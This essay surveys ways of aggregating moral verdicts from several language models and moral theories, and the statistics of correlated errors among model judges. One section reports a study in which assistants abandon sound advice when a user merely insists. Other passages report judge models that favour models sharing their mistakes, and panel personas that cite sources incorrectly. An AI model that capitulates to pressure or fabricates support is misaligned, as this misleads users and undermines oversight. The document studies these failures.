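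Yuan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, that people facing them often want a reference point, and that the method therefore aims at "coherence over correctness". They also distinguish a plausible minority view from poor performance, which they define as systematic divergence that probably comes from misunderstanding a concept. But the dissenter in the example also diverges systematically, and the scores don't distinguish it from a confused model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a successful adjustment is evidence that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but it could equally mean that the consensus contains a consistent mistake, which a model can learn just as well. They don't say what would make one consensus better than another.

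The comparison with people gives the method only modest support. On 400 dilemmas, the combined verdicts matched human ones 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, where random guessing between the two options would match 50% of the time. On the dilemmas that people found clearest, agreement rose to 68% and 78%. The raters were not experts, and the models are now old.

A separate set of examples compares the combined verdicts with those of ten Asian and ten European raters. In one, a young woman learns that her boyfriend is secretly dating her twin sister, and in anger she tells him about the sister's genetic disease. The Asian group found this acceptable under deontology but unacceptable under utilitarianism, and the European group found the reverse. The combined verdict was "unacceptable" under both, which does not show that the two groups disagreed.

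A hospital could avoid part of the problem by measuring each AI system's reliability against cases its ethics committee has already decided. A system that had often agreed with the committee would then be given more weight, even when it disagreed with all the others. This method requires human decisions to compare against, and it makes the committee's judgement the standard.

### A parliament of moral theories

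Another approach combines moral theories instead of models. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) consider a person who has to act but finds several theories plausible. They ask the person to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006.

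The delegates bargain before they vote. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, or propose a compromise. They expect a "proportional chances" vote, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A bloc with 60% of the seats could ignore everyone else under ordinary majority rule, but here it faces a 40% risk of losing to something it may hate, so it has a reason to look for an option that the minority can accept. A real lottery could pick an option with very few votes, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes.

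Newberry and Ord's main example is a diner called Kira who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie because it is the tastiest. Another 30% goes to a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favors the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which favors the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a rule against eating pork, which allows either of the other two dishes. Kira would choose the pie by following the most likely theory, and the linguine by picking the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

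The parliament's proponents admit a serious flaw. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's recommendation then depends on which pair of options it considers. Deciding many questions at once reduces the problem, but the bargaining soon becomes too complicated for anyone to work out.

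### Where voting and bargaining part

A computer needs a more precise rule than "delegates would probably agree". In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replace the imagined debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, the formula takes each theory's gain over a fallback that applies if talks fail, raises that gain to the power of the credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. It selects the option with the highest product.

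The numbers in one of their examples fit the sister's case. Suppose the committee has 60% credence in a theory that puts preventing harm first and 40% in one that puts confidentiality first. The doctor can warn the sister, stay silent, or invite her to routine screening without giving a reason. Under each theory, the best option scores 1, the worst 0 and the invitation 0.7. The fallback scores 0 under both.

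| Option | Harm prevention (60%) | Confidentiality (40%) | First-choice votes | Bargaining product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the sister | 1 | 0 | 60 | 1^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0^0.6 × 1^0.4 = 0 |
| Invite her to screening | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.7 |

A majority vote chooses the warning. Bargaining chooses the invitation, which is neither theory's first choice. Weighting the ratings by credence and averaging them also favours the invitation, by 0.7 to 0.6. If both theories rated the invitation at only 0.55, the average would favour the warning, but bargaining would still choose the invitation.

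The result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose the doctor stays silent if the theories fail to agree, as a cautious hospital might insist. The confidentiality theory then already has its best outcome. Bargaining only allows agreements that leave no theory worse off than the fallback, which rules out every other option, so the doctor stays silent even though the confidentiality theory has only 40% of the seats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for moral theories there is no fact about what happens when talks fail, so someone has to choose the fallback. They also show that the formula can give different recommendations depending on whether a person takes two decisions separately or together. In their 2019 draft they tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging by credence.

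### Parliaments made of language models

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a version with language models as the delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory better, and an evaluator scores the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence, wins. Although the delegates are meant to negotiate as if under proportional chances, this last step is a weighted average, so it could reject a compromise that the delegates would have reached by bargaining.

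The researchers tested only the evaluators, not the negotiation between delegates. They gave three chatbots 40 examples that people had scored under each theory, then asked for scores on 20 more. The chatbots' squared error was on average 57.3% lower than when they had no examples and gave one score for all three theories together. One score can't match three different targets, so the design guaranteed some of that improvement, and the examples probably account for more of it.

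More recent evidence suggests that finding a compromise is the hard part for a model. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, one model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One of them chose a plan to put to the vote, and any "no" vote gave every group a fallback payoff instead. The representatives passed all 37 proposed plans that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose blocked all 83 of the others. But the proposer picked a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 games, although two of the four available plans did, so a random pick would have succeeded half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, it succeeded in 31 of 60.

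Ali describes an earlier experiment, with a different model, that compared voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all of them at some group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. A parliament of models that decides by majority may therefore make many decisions, few of them compromises.

A design that needs less computation has one model simulate the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to list the people affected and the possible actions, simulate how rational bargainers would settle the matter, and treat the result as the moral answer. Because one model simulates every party in a single reply, its blind spots can affect all of them.

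### Choosing the rule is a moral choice

Voting, averaging and bargaining can give different answers from the same inputs, so someone has to choose a method. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that this choice is itself a moral decision. Their example is a platform deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. The photograph's historical value and its place in the public domain are two points for leaving it up, and the child's dignity is one against. If an option needs two favorable points to be permissible, the photograph stays. If a single unfavorable point rules an option out, neither leaving it up nor taking it down is permissible.

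Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet all three of these requirements: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options without being influenced by a third, and not letting one voter dictate the result. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adds that when context affects moral evaluations, a broad class of combining methods can fail even to respect unanimity.

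The rule also determines how much influence a passionate minority has. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users set their credences in different worldviews and compare several decision rules. Rethink Priorities notes that people who place enormous value on saving lives have little influence if the rule takes the median view, and possibly far more under approval voting or a credence-weighted average. Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions may belong to one person, whatever the others think. A patient might claim this about a genetic test, and no weighting of five models' scores would settle whether the patient is right.

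### What a single answer leaves out

A combined score of 0.5 on the sister's case could mean that every model rated the case as finely balanced, or that half rated the warning as clearly right and half as clearly wrong. Reporting the spread of the scores, or the vote, shows which. It also lets a doctor treat a 3–2 verdict with more caution than a 5–0 one, which Sasahara and colleagues argue can be a well-judged response.

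A margin still leaves out the reasons. The vote could be 3–2 whether the opponents of disclosure argue that it would put people off genetic tests or appeal to the patient's right to privacy. A committee can look for evidence of the first, but that evidence would not answer the appeal to privacy.

Some researchers would report the moral theories involved instead of a verdict. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 450 cases to assign each case shares of consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology and virtue ethics that add up to 1. Its 88.89% accuracy measures how often it picks the theory label the dataset assigns to a case, not whether a moral judgement is correct. A committee could learn from such shares that the sister's case is mostly about duties, but not which duty the dissenters think the doctor would break.

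A written minority opinion can do that if its stated reasons are sound enough to check, whether or not they produced the model's verdict. It can also add an option that wasn't on the ballot. For example, if the models vote only on whether to warn the sister, a dissenting model can still propose an invitation to routine screening.

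## The case for showing people the opposing arguments

When five models split 3–2 on the sister's case, the vote suggests to a hospital ethics committee that the case is hard, but gives it nothing to discuss. If the committee also sees the models' reasons, it can check a factual assumption with a geneticist and debate how much the patient's privacy should count.

Supporters of this view would give people the arguments and let them reach their own verdict. They also object to combining scores. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that discussion can bring out a consideration that changes what a case is about, so the earlier scores no longer apply. Yaacov cites research on structured case discussions in which healthcare staff uncovered considerations that nobody had noticed. A system that only adds up scores can fail because it "misunderstood what it was scoring in the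 first place".

### When disagreement is worth keeping

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives the most developed account of why disagreement is useful. It focuses on the people who build AI systems, such as those who label data or test models for dangers. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticize "perspectival homogenization", in which some step in the work shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. For example, if only a few of the people labeling hate speech recognize a particular slur, a majority vote can shut out their judgment.

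They think disagreement helps partly because people with different backgrounds know different things and make different mistakes. People also prepare better when they expect a challenge, and each side looks for evidence for its own view and for flaws in the other. Learning that a well-informed person disagrees is often a reason to be less confident. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach the same conclusion through different reasoning, which a vote count doesn't show.

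These benefits are greatest when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge that comes from a particular situation, and they are small in routine work. Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that whether a minority view deserves to be kept depends on what the dissenter is in a position to know. They draw on standpoint theory, a view from feminist philosophy that people who face a form of oppression and think it through together can come to notice things others miss. Belonging to the group is not enough to gain this insight, and outsiders can sometimes gain it by joining in that thinking.

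This is a problem for persona panels. Prompting a model to speak as a disability-rights advocate doesn't give it the experience or the shared work. At best, the model repeats what advocates have written.

Their main practical advice is to ask for reasons as well as judgements, and to let people respond to one another. They imagine a tester who notices a privacy risk because she knows of other data that an attacker could combine with a model's output. If everyone works alone, her vote looks like a stray error. In breast screening, by contrast, readers should decide before they see each other's decisions. A panel can follow both pieces of advice by recording every verdict separately and sharing the reasons afterwards.

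### Why not ask one assistant for both sides?

A single model can list arguments for and against warning the sister, at a fifth of the cost of a panel. However, it may drop one side when the user pushes back. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system can represent many views across all its users and still tell each user what that user already believes. They want three things from an assistant in a conversation about contested values:

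- **Scoping:** it marks a view as one among several reasonable ones.
- **Signalling:** it points out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence.
- **Repair:** it changes position only in response to new evidence or arguments, and not because the user insists.

They tested this with two-turn conversations. In a worked example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the model warns against it. The user replies, "You're being too cautious," and asks for confirmation. The model then says the plan makes sense, although the user has given no new reason.

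Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 such conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Of the replies in which Claude changed its position, coders judged that 18% rested on good reasons, 49% were plain capitulation, and the rest were mixed.

The coders counted unclear cases as capitulation, which raises the capitulation figure, and a third of the users' claims were broadly correct. The paper's combined score is also hard to interpret. It multiplies the marks for scoping, signalling and repair, so a reply without scoping scores zero. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies had scoping, yet the average score was 0.21, which is impossible if the average included every conversation. The simpler counts are more reliable, though they come from deliberately pushy prompts and from models that are now old.

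Even so, they suggest an advantage for a panel. Its members can write their arguments before the user says anything, so the arguments can't drift toward the user's opinion. The drift could return if the user then chats with one of the models.

### Accepting a verdict and understanding it

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts a moral verdict on trust may gain a true belief without understanding why it is true. Someone who understands can explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. A doctor who warns a patient's sister only because a machine recommended it will not know what to do when the next patient's disease has no treatment.

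*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) builds on this distinction. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word. If he points to the window, she sees the rain for herself. The second way of learning works even when the speaker is unreliable. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her new paper, and the joke leads her to find a real mistake. A model's rationale can help in the same way, even if it did not produce the verdict.

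They also warn of moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral questions to machines lose the ability to answer them. They compare this to how people who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way.

Defenders of moral testimony (believing a moral claim because someone else vouches for it) reply that trust is often the responsible choice. A doctor who is a close friend of the patient may have good reason to trust a colleague's judgement over their own. The sister also benefits more from a correct decision than from a mistaken one that the doctor can explain.

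This is a good reply when the doctor knows that an adviser is reliable. It helps much less with a split panel, because the doctor has to choose which models to trust, and a 3–2 majority may be no more reliable than a single model. The doctor then needs to know the models' reasons, even if trusting others on moral questions is generally fine.

### Jiminy: finding the conflict by formal argument

Systems other than language models can also supply opposing arguments. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a moral adviser for machines that serve several parties at once. Each party supplies its norms as if-then rules, and the program chains the rules into arguments.

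In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The program builds five arguments:

- **The parents:** this is bad behavior, so the home should alert the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police.
- **The manufacturer:** the company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it.
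- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the home should call the police.
- **The teenager:** if the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not count as illegal.
- **The home's own observations:** the smoking is recreational.

The program then works out which arguments attack which. The observation defeats the teenager's medical excuse. The legal argument conflicts with both the parents' and the manufacturer's. Next, it looks for sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict, answer every attack from outside, and cannot grow larger. It finds two. One contains the legal argument and the observation, and the other contains the parents' argument, the manufacturer's argument and the observation.

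A person could use this to see that the medical excuse has failed on the facts and that the remaining choice is between the law and the family's authority. But the program then makes that choice itself, using its designers' ranking of values. When legality ranks highest, one method of comparing the two sets favors calling the police, and another rates the sets as equal.

A later version puts off ranking anyone for as long as possible. Liao, Pardo and colleagues, in *The Jiminy Advisor*, define a moral dilemma as a situation in which at least one obligation must be violated. The program checks for one at four levels and stops as soon as it finds none:

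1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms require separately, and checks whether the results conflict.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together, so that one party's argument can defeat another's.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that a single argument can combine rules from different stakeholders.
4. It applies preset rules about which stakeholder is most competent in this kind of situation.

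The third level can produce arguments that no stakeholder would make alone. In the smart home, the manufacturer promises privacy except where it has a legal duty, and the law's norms include such a duty. Combining the two removes the manufacturer's objection to calling the police, but the parents' objection remains.

Jiminy does not pass dilemmas to people, but a hospital could stop it after the third level and give the committee any conflict that remains. The committee would then see which obligations clash and who holds them. However, someone has to write every norm in advance, and the program's output can't include a consideration that nobody wrote down.

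An argument map can also be reduced to a score. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that builds on Jiminy, describes an earlier framework in which each judge represents one moral value. In one version, a judge left with two arguments for an action and one against returns a score of two thirds. The system then merges the judges' scores into a single training reward that omits the reasons behind them.

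### ADEPT: a simulated ethics committee

Language models can supply arguments without hand-written rules. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a panel of personas in which OpenAI's o3 model plays every member of an ethics committee. A file for each persona sets out its principles, typical questions, style of argument and forbidden moves. The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot. The system records every prompt, speech and vote, and a neutral "summariser" then writes a one-page report.

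The test case was a health service in England with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. The personas chose among four rules:

- **Reallocate:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user gets much worse.
- **Lottery for ties:** rank patients by their chance of survival, and settle a tie for the last ventilator with a lottery that favors people from deprived areas and frontline health staff.
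- **No reallocation:** allocate once by chance of survival, and never take a ventilator away to give it to someone else.
- **Essential workers first:** reallocate as in the first rule, but give extra points to essential workers.

Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing two of the six personas the second time.

| Persona | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
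| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | No reallocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | (absent) |
| Deontologist | (absent) | No reallocation |
| Legal adviser | (absent) | Lottery for ties |

The lottery won 4–2 in both debates, but three of the four personas who took part in both changed their votes, and the arguments changed too. A committee that saw only the result would miss these changes. In the first debate, the Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to help another comes close to intentional killing. In the second, the legal adviser argued that it could violate the right to life under European human rights law. The consequentialist then took lawsuits, lost public trust and harm to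 staff into account, and dropped its support for reallocation.

Whoever picks the personas therefore influences which arguments people read. Neither debate included a patient or a patient's family. In a blog post about the project, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny writes that if an Indigenous health advocate is left out, for example, certain injustices might never come up.

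It is uncertain how much the new personas affected the votes. Zohny ran each panel only once, and the model's answers were partly random, so the same six personas might have voted differently on a second try. Repeating each debate 20 times with the same personas would show how often the votes change. Zohny also suggests that the lottery may have won twice because the underlying model leans toward solutions that seem fair and uncontroversial.

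A persona can also misrepresent the view it is supposed to defend. The care ethicist supported its claims about moral distress and public trust with incorrect citations. The consequentialist valued preserving public trust and avoiding other harms at about 75 years of healthy life, with no data or method behind the number. Zohny also found the personas neater and sometimes more rigid than real people. A committee that rejects a persona's weak argument may wrongly believe it has answered the people who hold that view. Zohny proposes that experts review the personas, and disability advocates would be the obvious people to check the persona that represents them.

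### What people do with moral advice from AI

The case for showing people opposing arguments assumes that they will use them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three experiments with people in the UK. The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

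In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some were told it came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, although people rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment varied the adviser's track record. The 490 participants first asked an AI system their own questions, and it gave either sensible advice or useless advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the bad adviser far lower. Yet when both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma, it was equally persuasive.

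In the third experiment, the most important here, all 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. Some read plausible reasons, some read only a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel undervalued. The plausible reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points toward the advice, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. They report that Krügel and colleagues, using a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, also found that adding a justification made no difference.

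These results count against the expectation that people will weigh a panel's arguments carefully, but they don't refute it. The experiments measured whether people changed their answers, not whether they understood the issue better. The plausible reasons may also have added little that people couldn't have thought of themselves, since everyone knows that $300 is more than $200. A committee facing an unfamiliar medical case might find such reasons more useful.

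More importantly, each participant saw only one adviser. When two models give opposite recommendations, people can't follow both. They might then read the reasons, or they might follow whichever recommendation matches their own view.

### Tools that help people deliberate

The best-known experiment on AI-supported deliberation had a different aim, which was to help people find common ground. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine, which takes the opinions of people in a group, drafts a statement that they might all endorse, and revises it in response to their criticisms. According to Zohny's summary of the results, people rated its statements as fairer and of higher quality than those of human mediators, and groups moved toward consensus. The statements also took account of minority criticisms.

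More recent work tries to help people understand a disagreement without ending it. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype for subjects such as abortion and immigration. The paper starts from John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least help people understand why they hold their own.

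A CONSIDER user picks a topic and explains a position to one AI agent, which summarizes it for the user to correct. A second agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including their core values and main reason for rejecting the user's view. A third uses the profile to argue with the user and tries to work out whether the dispute is about facts or values. Other models then analyze the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed and differed. Because the profile is finished before the argument begins, the opponent is less likely to give in to the user, the weakness that Vishwarupe and colleagues found in ordinary assistants.

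Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet measured its effects on users. None of these studies tests whether seeing several models disagree helps people think better about a moral question. A hospital could test this by showing some doctors only a panel's vote and others both the vote and the arguments. It could then change a fact, such as whether the sister's disease is treatable, and ask the doctors which reasons still apply. If Hills is right about what understanding involves, those who understood the arguments should do better on the changed case.

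### False balance, overload and convenient reasons

Giving each side equal space can make a weak view seem credible. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend balance when the competing views are equally well justified. When there is a justified consensus, they recommend giving each view space in proportion to its support, because equal space would exaggerate the views of outliers. The most common split in Madur's panel was 4–1, and a page with one column for each side would give the lone model half the space.

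Giving each position space in proportion to its support has its own problem, since the lone dissenter is sometimes right. It is better to report the vote, check each argument's factual claims, and then give more space to the arguments that hold up best. That takes human work, and people may disagree about which arguments held up.

Overload is easier to reduce. If six personas each produce an opening statement, a rebuttal and a final vote, the committee receives 18 texts on one case, and a busy committee will probably read only the summary. The model that writes the summary then has much of the influence the panel was supposed to spread. Since leading models tend to cite similar principles, a clerk could instead merge the repeated arguments and keep a link to each original. The committee might then have three or four distinct reasons to read.

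The hardest problem may be that people can use a panel to find support for what they already believe. Models can write a polished case for almost any position, so a doctor who wants to stay silent will usually find a good paragraph in favor of silence. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that opposing arguments can strengthen a person's original view when the person feels that their identity is under attack, and that some users will treat the exchange as a debate to win. A committee could ask its members to write down their view, their reasons and what would change their mind before reading the panel's arguments. Members could still favor the arguments they already agreed with, but it would be harder for them to pretend that those arguments were the reason for their choice.

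## The case that agreement among models proves little

A hospital that sends only split cases to its ethics committee assumes that when its five models agree, they are usually right. Suppose all five answer that the doctor must not warn the patient's sister about a disease, because each was trained on older medical texts that describe it as untreatable. Regulators have since approved a drug, but the 5–0 vote looks the same as it would if the models were right, so the hospital doesn't send the case to the committee and the sister never hears about the drug.

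Sceptics expect false agreement, in which two or more models accept the same wrong answer, to happen often. Developers train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes use one model's outputs to train another. Five models may therefore repeat a single mistake with no disagreement among them.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two judges are wrong together, using their error rates, p1 and p2, and the correlation r between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as more of the errors fall on the same questions.

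false agreement = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

If two judges have error rates p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on p1 × p2 of the questions, on average. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlated errors. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are both wrong give the same answer, so comparing their answers can't reveal the mistake.

Suppose one judge is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. The square root comes to about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. In 1,000 cases, the better judge makes 50 errors:

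| Correlation of errors | Cases where both are wrong | Better judge's errors exposed by disagreement | Cases where the judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 (90%) | 860 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 (half) | about 899 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 | 950 |

A correlation of 0.69 is the highest possible at these error rates, because the judges can't share more errors than the better one makes. The last column is a problem for treating agreement as a sign of quality. Agreement rises from 86% to 95%, but neither judge becomes more accurate, and comparing them no longer catches any of the better judge's errors.

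### Capable models make similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' errors overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
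|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even independent readers would choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on errors 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

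In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates expected agreement from each model's accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

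Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

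Newer models also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a system that returns only probabilities. The models judged work that people had already rated, such as student essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time.

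This kind of grading is closer to moral judgement than an exam is, because the standard is what human raters thought. On criteria with several levels, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. This doesn't prove that the people were right, because the ratings could be noisy or the models could tend to mark lower than people do.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, then

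effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging judges' answers cancels much of their independent error, but not an error they all make. The effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. Nine judges count as nine if the correlation, r, is 0, and as one if r is 1. At a correlation of 0.44, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective size above 1/r, which is about 2.3.

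Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The correlation was 0.44 when the models chose the better of two chatbot replies.

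The majority vote on the sentence pairs was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Telling the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse because it raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate vote-counting didn't help much either. An expectation-maximization method, of the same general type as the one Yuan and colleagues used for moral verdicts, scored 70.7%.

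People did better on this measure, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the question set. These figures are rough because Kohli drew the labels at random from the pooled responses rather than following ten particular people.

Even the effective panel size can hide the worst failures, in which every judge is wrong, because it depends only on how the errors of each pair of judges overlap. Suppose each of three judges makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and each pair shares 40 of them. If the three pairs share the same 40 errors, all three judges are wrong together in 40 cases. If each pair shares a different 40, all three are never wrong together. The correlations between pairs are the same in both situations, so the effective panel size is too.

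Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models in large panels all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no voting rule could have produced a correct answer to those. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between every pair of models had predicted 2.3%.

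Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Models can also all fail an open-ended problem without agreeing, because they can give different wrong answers. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 items but gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them.

### Does mixing developers help?

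The obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this remedy with 15 open models from five families (lines of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Each model judged the same true and false claims. The researchers recorded the models' yes-or-no answers and used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They defined false agreement as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

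With one type of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

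The benefit is so small because, under the formula, correlation produced only about half of the false agreement, and the rest was the product of the two error rates. A modest drop in correlation therefore reduces false agreement by about one percentage point, which a less accurate partner can easily cancel out. That happened in part of this study, where two families had only one model each, both less accurate than average. With those models excluded, the second type of probe gave 8.4% both within and across families.

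Kohli's results also give little reason to expect models from different developers to make independent errors. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each paired models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective panel size fell from 2.2 to 1.9, slightly more than the smaller number of judges would explain.

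Using models from different developers is still sensible when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In Chen's tests, a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the quality was similar. But a hospital shouldn't assume that models from five developers will give it five independent opinions. It would learn more by running candidate models on cases the committee has already decided and counting how often they disagree with the committee on the same cases.

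### Proving a shared error without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They gave the models pairs of contradictory claims, one claim at a time, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error.

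Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, they also both accept the true claim, so the check proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4, they both reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so nobody could tell them from correct ones without knowing which claim is true.

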